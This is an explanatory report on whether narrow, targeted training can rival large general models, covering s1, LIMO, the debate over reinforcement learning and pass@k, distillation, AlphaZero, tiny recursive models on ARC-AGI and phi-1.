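The ranges run from a general model's default setting to a setting with more thinking time. Any lead Composer 2 had over Anthropic's models lasted at most two months. Composer 2.5 roughly matched Opus 4.7 and was 13 points behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, the test furthest from Cursor's own product.

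Composer 2.5's advantage was price. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked it third on its coding index, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* also notes. Artificial Analysis found that it cost roughly a tenth to a sixtieth as much as the higher-effort versions of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that ranked above it. For someone who runs a coding model all day, that saving may matter more than a few benchmark points.

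None of these comparisons isolates the effect of specialisation. The base models differ, and the Opus and GPT scores on the two public tests come from their own developers, who may have used different set-ups. Anthropic and OpenAI also train their models heavily on code, so the table compares a company that trains for code alone with companies that train for code among many other things.

Cursor ran another controlled experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The team gave copies three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards at the end. Even for a model with a single job, reinforcement learning worked better when combined with next-token training.

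Cursor estimates that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into its own training on top of Kimi, the open base model. If Kimi accounts for the other 15%, the later stages used nearly six times as much compute as the base, which shows how large targeted training has become. Cursor did not test whether these stages would have worked on a much weaker base, but its plans suggest that it expects a stronger one to help. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

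Elsewhere the figures are mostly second-hand. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* cites reports that specialised models gained 10 to 30 percentage points on well-defined tasks such as classification and extraction. It also describes how Datadog, which monitors computer systems, pretrained its own model, with at most 2.5 billion parameters, to forecast measurements such as server load. Datadog found that the model worked better when the training data left out public datasets entirely. Web text contains little about how a server's load will change in the next hour, so a general language model has no obvious head start there, unlike in law and medicine, which people have written about extensively.

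### A society of specialists

A single specialist model can't replace a general one, but many working together might. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), from a Princeton group, proposes "societies" of small models, each superhuman in one domain. Developers would build a formal description of a field, such as a knowledge graph, then generate a curriculum from it and train a small model on that curriculum. A coordinating model would split a user's request into parts and send each to the right specialist. The small models could run on phones, which would save energy. The paper argues that energy use now comes mainly from answering questions rather than from training.

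The saving is plausible if the small models are good enough. For evidence of this, the proposal relies a good deal on the group's two medical studies, which are subject to all the limits of ICD-Bench. It also cites systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any general model of its time. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be superhuman, but it can't read a patient's notes or explain its output to a coordinator. The societies themselves, and the case studies in medicine, engineering and education, are planned research that has not yet produced findings.

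The programme also needs a reliable graph for every field. Medicine has one because experts have spent decades agreeing on its vocabulary. Dedhia and colleagues acknowledge that law and banking have no standard equivalent. Building one by hand would require much of the work that caused Cyc to fail, though language models could help.

Eric Drexler, who has argued since 2019 that advanced AI could take the form of many coordinated services, makes an economic case for specialists. As Drexler (2025) explains in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, training compute grows with parameters × tokens, and developers usually increase the two together. If the number of tokens is *k* times the number of parameters *N*, then

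training compute = 6 × *N* × *kN* = 6*kN*²

A model a tenth of the size therefore costs a hundredth as much to train. A developer could train 100 models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 with 5 billion, for the price of one with 500 billion. The 10,000 small models would have 50 trillion parameters in total, a hundred times as many as the large one, and so could store far more knowledge. Drexler thinks the main obstacles were the human effort of building specialists and coordinating them, and that AI is now removing both.

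The arithmetic is right, but it depends on each small model training on very little text. If the large model trains on 10 trillion tokens, each 5-billion-parameter model gets only 100 billion. Llama 3 8B, which is not much bigger, trained on 15 trillion. Giving all 10,000 small models that much text would take 150 times the compute of the large model, and most of that compute would be used to teach every model the same English and arithmetic.

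Drexler proposes keeping large models as coordinators, so that "generality itself becomes a specialty". Drexler's main example, a Stanford system called Biomni, uses a general language model to run 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. This is good evidence that specialised tools make a general model more useful, but the knowledge in a database doesn't have to come from a specialised language model.

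The usual objection to such proposals is that specialist models themselves depend on large-scale pretraining. QwQ-Med-3 started from a pretrained model and learned from questions and reasoning generated by Gemini. Composer started from Kimi, and Med-PaLM 2 from PaLM 2. BloombergGPT was trained from scratch, but nearly half of its training text was general. Drexler partly anticipates this objection in a footnote, noting that fine-tuning can add specialised abilities to a model of any size and avoids some of the cost of building specialists.

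Sharing a base model also makes it practical to train many specialists. Teaching Llama 3 8B the small library that Yang and colleagues used took about 1/15,000 of the compute used to pretrain it. At that rate, training 10,000 specialists, each on its own library, would take about two-thirds as much compute as pretraining their shared base.

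## How much skill can targeted training add to a pretrained model?

Specialists that share a base model are cheap to build only if each one needs little further training. Competition mathematics requires surprisingly little. In early 2025, two teams turned an ordinary open model into a strong mathematical reasoner with no more than a thousand worked examples.

### A thousand worked examples

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, over half of them in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They narrowed these down to 1,000, mostly by discarding questions that the model they planned to train could already answer, then choosing from 50 subjects and favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. To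 make the model reason for longer, they replaced the marker that ended its reasoning with the word "Wait", which often led it to find its own mistakes.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same model on 817 problems chosen from tens of millions. They kept problems that strong reasoning models often failed to solve, and solutions that explained and checked each step carefully.

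| Model | Worked examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tested by the s1 team | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with longer thinking | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tested by the LIMO team | none | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
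| DeepSeek's R1-Distill 32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The s1 team took one answer per problem and the LIMO team averaged over 16 answers, which may explain why the same starting model scored 26.7% in the s1 test and 16.5% in the LIMO test. The gains are still too large to be noise.

The number of training examples understates the work involved. Muennighoff and colleagues generated solutions to 59,029 questions, then selected 1,000 for training. Choosing 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered AIME scores by around 30% on average compared with their selection. Training on all 59,029 gave little more than training on the selected 1,000.

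### Was the ability already there?

Ye and colleagues argue that pretraining had already given the model the mathematics it needed and that their examples only showed it how to use this knowledge. They point out that Llama 3's pretraining included 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice the size of Llama 2's entire training data.

An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions in the s1 examples correct. That would be a poor way to teach new mathematics, so it gives some support to the idea that the model was mainly learning a way of working, such as writing out long arguments and going back after a mistake.

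A better test is to give the same examples to a model with weaker pretraining. Ye's team did this with Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same size and design as Qwen2.5 but had less high-quality mathematical text and code in its pretraining data. It scored only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with LIMO's 57.1% and 94.8%. The two starting models also differed in their later training, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap. Still, the result counts against the strong claim, since 817 excellent examples did so little for a model only one generation older.

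Worked examples may do more than draw out skills the base model already has. DeepSeek's model, trained on 800 times as many examples as s1, solved about five more AIME problems than s1's best result, although its examples also came from a stronger teacher. Researchers have to look at a base model's rare successes as well as its usual answers to find out what it can already do. Reinforcement learning also depends on those rare successes.

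### Reinforcement learning step by step

Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody to write the solutions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only problems and an automatic check. Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at a problem, often 8 or 16, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
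3. The program works out each attempt's advantage, which is how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. Training makes every token in the attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and every token in those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The updated model then attempts more problems.

The formula for the third step is

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

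Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to 2.65, so a rare success has more influence on the model than a common one.

The program checks only the final answer, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the key idea. These errors in credit average out over many groups, because good steps appear more often in attempts that succeed.

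### The starting problem

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about which attempt came closest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model could learn the most from the hardest problems, but these are also the ones where all its attempts are most likely to fail.

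If the model succeeds at a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 15% of the time, and a group of 100 about 63% of the time. Most groups of 16 are wasted, but training on the others raises the success rate, and once it reaches 5%, more than half of the groups contain a success. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group of 16 in 600 contains a success, and at 0% the model has nothing to learn from, however many attempts it makes.

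A language model gives every possible text some probability, so its success rate on a problem is never exactly zero, but a rate of one in a billion is too low to be useful. Training on easier problems can raise it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts then goes from about 4% to 95%, although the model has only improved at steps it could already do some of the time.

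Wang's team tested targeted training on made-up algebra, such as adding numbers written in a cipher. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. The original models failed some problems in all 128 attempts. The trained models solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their success rate on that 22.6% averaged about 60%. Some of the models also got worse at operations they had already mastered.

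### Do base models catch up when they get more attempts?

Whether any of this counts as a new ability has been in dispute since 2025. Much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large *k*, the measure shows which problems a model can ever solve. Training can raise one and lower the other, as in this invented test with two problems:

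| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every AIME problem that their trained versions could. They assigned quite high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could have generated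 them.

Base models given many attempts do not seem to succeed only by guessing. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the base models had solved, and most had at least one valid solution. Guessing was a concern because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by luck.

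Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found that after reinforcement learning, more questions lost a correct solution than gained one.

ProRL, an Nvidia project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than most academic experiments, provided evidence on the other side. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *RL Grokking Recipe* that the model became able to solve new problems on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly puzzles with shapes made of letters. Because ProRL trained on a large mixture of tasks, it was hard to tell what caused the gains.

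Sun's team therefore tested models on problems whose solutions they could not have seen in pretraining. The team invented a programming language for Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A typical task is to accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

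The team then gave the model partial credit for the share of test cases its program passed. This helped for about 100 training steps, although almost none of the programs passed every test. The team then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved under 1% of problems, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

It is hard to describe this as making an existing solution more likely, at least in any practical sense. But the model could already write programs and follow the rules of an unfamiliar language, and the partial credit gave it information that a pass-or-fail score would have left out.

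### What would settle the dispute

Studies disagree partly because they test different problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of a small model's training data. They pretrained it on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on harder problems. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations worked less well because they were too hard for the model.

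Zhang's team also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second kind of story, which used the same arithmetic in a different setting. When these stories made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning couldn't carry the skill over to the new setting. At 1%, which is still 100 million of the 10 billion tokens, the skill carried over well, even to problems with 20 operations.

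Results from 2026 also suggest that falling pass@k scores are weaker evidence than they seemed. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe that a problem solved once in eight attempts will almost certainly be solved at least once in 256. Further practice on it can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions more alike, which can lower its chances on other problems. In one of their runs, three-quarters of the training raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A model might learn from failures alone if the method penalises them directly instead of comparing them with the group of attempts, since making wrong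 attempts less likely makes others more likely.

Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a teacher. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find problems at the edge of its ability. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these, ran reinforcement learning, and repeated the process twice. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training can raise a model's limits, but the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone because the models also learned from the teacher's solutions.

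Without a teacher, models seem to learn new methods much less often than they learn to use old ones better. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suited half of the puzzles, but at first the model chose between them at random. Through reinforcement learning, it learned which to use, and its accuracy on harder puzzles rose to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and none discovered the other.

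Large models may go through both processes in turn. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning on a base model with a trillion parameters. They report that a first phase of "discovery" widened the range of problems the model could solve, and a longer phase of "sharpening" refined how it solved them. The model also learned from fewer attempts than one with 104 billion parameters and reached a higher peak performance, so the same kind of training helped the stronger base model more.

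To settle the dispute, researchers would need to follow individual problems instead of averages, counting how many the model gains and how many it loses, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends. They would need tasks that pretraining can't have covered, checks that a guess can't pass, and training without a teacher. They would also need a great many attempts at each problem, because 128 straight failures show only that the success rate is probably below about 2.3%. A model with a 0.24% success rate, as on Wang's five-step problem, would have a nearly 75% chance of failing all 128 attempts.

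Sun's experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions. Together with the controlled arithmetic results, it is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce skills that a base model lacked for practical purposes, as long as the model already has the component skills and the training rewards its early progress. There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning can teach the component skills themselves. But most of these studies used small models and short runs, so their results may understate what weeks of training on thousands of chips can do.

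The dispute also matters less to users than to theorists. A mathematician with a proof checker can pick out one correct proof from 256 attempts, but a hospital has no such checker for 256 treatment plans. For the hospital, a model that is right 90% of the time has an ability that a model with one good plan in 256 lacks.

### Borrowing a teacher's training

Distillation avoids the starting problem because the teacher writes the solution, so the student doesn't have to find one. Fine-tuning then makes each of the solution's tokens more probable, even those the student would almost never have written. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried, unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning.

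LIMO and s1 also rely on distillation. The s1 examples came from Gemini, and many of LIMO's solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models. Distillation is targeted training that depends on the teacher's pretraining. Fine-tuning s1 took about seven chip-hours, but that figure excludes most of the computation behind the result.

Students trained this way don't usually overtake their teachers, either. On AIME 2024, Gemini scored 60.0% and its student s1 scored 56.7%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% and its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%. A model can also be trained on its own solutions. The Ring-Zero team collected their model's shortest correct solutions, had the model remove redundant passages, and retrained the original base model on the result. This made its reasoning shorter and its training more stable, but it took reinforcement learning to produce the solutions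 in the first place.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks distillation explains why open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can collect a model's answers through its public interface, while its developer's training methods stay private. His explanation is plausible, but competitors also read the same papers and hire from one another, so the short gap doesn't show that data matters most.

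### The market for examples and practice

A developer with the strongest model has no better one to copy, so it pays people. Recruiting firms such as Mercor and Surge find specialists to write worked examples, explain their reasoning and draw up rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer must contain. Patel's examples from their job advertisements include:

- Word experts to turn old documents into polished files
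- lawyers to write realistic reviews of company mergers
- management consultants to write market research

Patel, a commentator, estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. These figures are unaudited but indicate the rough scale.

The industry also builds practice environments, often called RL gyms. An environment for booking travel might contain a copy of an airline's website, a request such as booking the cheapest flight that arrives before noon, and a program that checks whether the model booked the right one. The model can then practise repeatedly without buying real tickets. Patel notes that a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times during training, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

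Expert examples and environments work well together. If a model has never booked a flight, the environment gives it nothing to learn from. A few hundred demonstrations may raise its success rate from almost nothing to a few percent, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. Rubrics help as partial credit did in Manufactoria, since a draft contract that meets six of ten requirements scores better than one that meets two.

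### How far the skills transfer

Developers would need to buy fewer examples if training on one task improved many others. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train some copies of a model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of operations. Training on single operations helped very little with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. Reinforcement learning also held up better on longer problems than fine-tuning on worked solutions.

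This seems to contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models could do chains of operations after learning single ones. The results probably differ because the models had different weaknesses. Wang's models often failed at individual steps of an unfamiliar algebra, so improving the steps improved the chains. On He's hardest tasks, the model was already nearly perfect at single steps but had trouble keeping track of intermediate results, which single steps don't require.

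Training a model to combine steps also improves its performance on longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the second depends on the answer to the first. Training on these pairs, instead of separate problems, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 46% to 74%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and with new arrangements of operations, although some lopsided arrangements stayed difficult.

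Transfer is much worse when a problem needs a different idea. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy on mathematics problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most cases after reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Their models handled more crowded boxes and new combinations of moving parts, but did poorly when a special starting position made the ball's path repeat, which required a different approach.

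Results for transfer between subjects are mixed. Training on LIMO's 817 examples, all mathematics and none in Chinese, raised the model's score on a Chinese mathematics competition from 27.3% to 75.4%, and on the science questions in GPQA from 48.0% to 66.7%. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did. It also cites work in which reasoning learned this way helped much less with general questions than with problems that have checkable answers.

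Broader evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares trends on four measures. Three of them sped up around the time that reasoning models appeared in 2024:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks
- a combined mathematics score
- the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, as measured by the evaluator METR

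Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on these measures. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models taking it must write working code in five attempts without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused recent reinforcement learning on that kind of set-up.

If this explanation is right, much of the acceleration came from training for particular kinds of work and didn't spread even to a somewhat unusual programming test. But WeirdML is only one test, with about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could be hard to detect. Models also kept improving on it at a steady rate, so something, such as better pretraining or modest transfer, was helping them with a task outside the focus of recent training.

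### Is generality assembled piece by piece?

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng argues that today's models owe their breadth largely to laborious data work. He agrees that pretraining on the public web made language models far more general than earlier programs, but says progress became piecemeal after developers had used most of the open web. To improve a model's knowledge of a niche in healthcare, developers find or generate a large amount of text about it, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many practice environments. Ng expects this work to continue for many years and to keep producing rapid progress.

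The market for expert examples and WeirdML both fit this description. But the pieces are less separate than Ng's account might suggest, since training on a few hundred mathematics problems also improved LIMO's answers about science. The pieces also take less training to add when the base model is better, as the two generations of Qwen showed. Ng is describing work on top of large-scale pretraining, so his view supports the weak claim but not the strong one.

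Training a model one skill at a time can still be worth the cost. Hiring hundreds of experts to teach one person to format documents would make no sense, but a model can use that skill in billions of conversations. Patel makes this argument for common office tasks, which developers can identify and train for in advance. The argument is weaker for jobs that regularly produce problems developers didn't anticipate, and Patel counts software engineering among them.

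## Can a capable model be trained from scratch on small, selected data?

LIMO's 817 problems and Ng's piecemeal data work both build on a pretrained model. Testing the strong claim directly requires training a model from random parameters on a modest amount of well-chosen data. Researchers have tried this with board games, visual puzzles and small language models, and some of the results are excellent. But the headline figures usually omit part of what went into the training, such as the number of practice games or the larger model that wrote the training text.

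### AlphaZero and data made from rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without seeing a single human game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it generated its own data:

1. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
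2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. They favour moves that the network rates highly and that the program has not yet tried often.
3. The program picks a move in proportion to how often the simulations chose it, then does the same for the other side.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

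(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

Here *z* is the actual result, *v* is the network's estimate, *π* is the share of simulations that chose each move, and *p* is the probability the network gave that move. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the simulation shares. Another term keeps the weights small.

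Looking ahead makes the program stronger than the network alone, so the network always has a slightly better player to imitate. The method also largely avoids the starting problem described earlier, in which a model that always fails learns nothing, because even when two beginners play each other, one of them sometimes wins.

AlphaZero learned without human data, but it had to play an enormous number of games. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Training for chess took 44 million games, about as many as 240 people would play at ten games a day for 50 years. If an average chess game lasted 90 moves, counting both players, the program ran about 3 trillion simulations. Shogi took 24 million games and Go 21 million. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and another 64 to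 train the network.

Exact rules made that experience easy to generate. The program could work out the position after any move without playing a real opponent, and score every finished game without a judge. A hospital can't simulate 44 million courses of treatment this way, because nobody has exact rules for how a patient will respond, and doctors may disagree about which outcome is best.

Self-play also teaches only what follows from the rules of the game. More games would not teach AlphaZero English words such as "bishop" or facts such as who the mayor of Lisbon is. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go, so no single network could play all three.

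David Silver, who led the work, still thinks this approach can go much further. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence from experience without imitating human data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that chess skills wouldn't automatically transfer to another field, though the learning method might. The company has no product yet, so the best evidence for its approach still comes from tasks with clear rules.

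### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as moving every shape to the bottom. The solver then has two tries to apply the rule to a new grid.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a network with 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from scratch on these puzzles. It did better than several pretrained models with thousands of times as many parameters:

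| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), its predecessor | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 with thinking | 66.7% | 16.0% |

TRM has only two layers, which it uses repeatedly. It stores a current answer and a separate list of numbers for intermediate work. In each cycle, it updates the intermediate work six times and then the answer once. Three cycles of seven updates, each using both layers, amount to 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers of processing. During training, the answer is compared with the correct one and then revised, for up to 16 rounds.

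After training on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, the two-layer version of TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, while a larger, four-layer version solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the drop to overfitting, in which a network fits its few training examples too closely. This is a problem for anyone hoping to reach general ability by enlarging TRM, at least without much more data.

The training set for ARC-AGI-1 was also larger than its 960 original tasks, because the program made about 1,000 versions of each by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or moving the grids. Each version had its own label of 512 adjustable numbers. The labels contain up to 490 million numbers in total, about 70 times the headline figure of 7 million parameters. Training took about three days on four H100 chips, almost as many chip-hours as Yang and colleagues used to teach Llama 3 8B their 265 articles.

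The labels matter because TRM receives only the new grid and the label when it solves a task, not the task's example pairs. It must learn what each label means during training, so the training set included the example pairs from the test tasks, though not the answers. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), replacing the right label with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. Running the model on 1,000 versions of each task and taking a vote added nearly 11 percentage points to accuracy.

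ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had found much the same with HRM, which uses the same kind of labels. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with the 41% its developers had reported on public ones. The lower score is still impressive for a model with 27 million parameters. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM when trained the same way, so HRM's special design mattered little. Training HRM to refine its answers contributed much more to its score.

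ARC Prize also trained HRM on only the 400 public test tasks, again using just their example pairs, and it still scored 31%. So most of its success came from learning each test task separately, and only about ten points came from practice on other puzzles. The benchmark permits training on these example pairs, and the result shows that targeted training from scratch can solve a puzzle from a few examples. But this training produces solutions to particular puzzles rather than a model that can solve a new one.

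General models have since scored far higher than TRM. There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* lists a score of 85.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, as reported by OpenAI. TRM's 7.8% came from the public tasks, which can't explain much of the gap because ARC Prize designed the public and hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2 to be equally difficult.

Specialised systems have improved too. The best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The 2026 winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winning systems run offline, but that alone isn't evidence that a system can do without pretraining, because any pretrained model with downloadable weights can also run offline.

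The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in an interactive environment without explaining the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The original TRM couldn't attempt this test because it takes one grid as input and outputs another. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes many variations on TRM's design, but most of this work still concerns puzzles.

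### phi-1 and its textbooks

Puzzles need no knowledge of the world, so language models are a better test of whether selected data can replace a large corpus. The best-known attempt is phi-1, a small programming model that Microsoft released in 2023. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, argued that ordinary code is a poor teacher, because much of it is repetitive or makes sense only alongside other files. They wanted training data that was as clear and self-contained as a good textbook, and used three sources:

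- about 6 billion tokens of code and programming discussions from the web, selected for their educational value
- under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5
- about 180 million tokens of Python exercises with solutions, also written by GPT-3.5

The model had 1.3 billion parameters and went through the first two sources about eight times, which took under four days on eight chips. It then trained on the exercises for seven hours. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, it solved 50.6%. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, solved 33.6%, or about 41% with a more helpful prompt. By the usual rule, phi-1 took

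6 × 1.3 billion × 51 billion ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ operations,

about 1/230 of StarCoder's total.

One objection was that the exercises resembled the test. Gunasekar's team looked for HumanEval problems that had a close match among the exercises, then retrained phi-1 without the matching exercises:

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder with helpful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
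| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

The retrained model did just as well overall, so phi-1 was not simply copying memorised solutions. StarCoder also scored lower on the unmatched problems. But phi-1 led StarCoder only on the kinds of problem its exercises covered. A separate team at Microsoft wrote 50 unusual problems without seeing the exercises, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% on these problems and StarCoder scored 51%. Matching StarCoder with so little compute is still a remarkable result, though a weaker one than the HumanEval scores suggest.

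The model was also narrow. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledge that it worked mainly in Python, knew little about less common software packages, and did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes. StarCoder had learned many programming languages, so some of its extra compute went into abilities that these tests don't measure.

Most importantly for the strong claim, phi-1 depended on larger models. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 pieces of code for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings selected the rest. A smaller version of phi-1, with 350 million parameters, solved 12% of HumanEval after training on unselected code, 18% with selected code, 20% with the textbooks added, and 45% after the exercises. Most of the improvement came from the textbooks and exercises, which GPT-3.5 had written. OpenAI had used about 3 × 10²³ operations to pretrain GPT-3, from which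 it developed GPT-3.5. The figure for phi-1's training excludes this computation, which was nearly 800 times as large.

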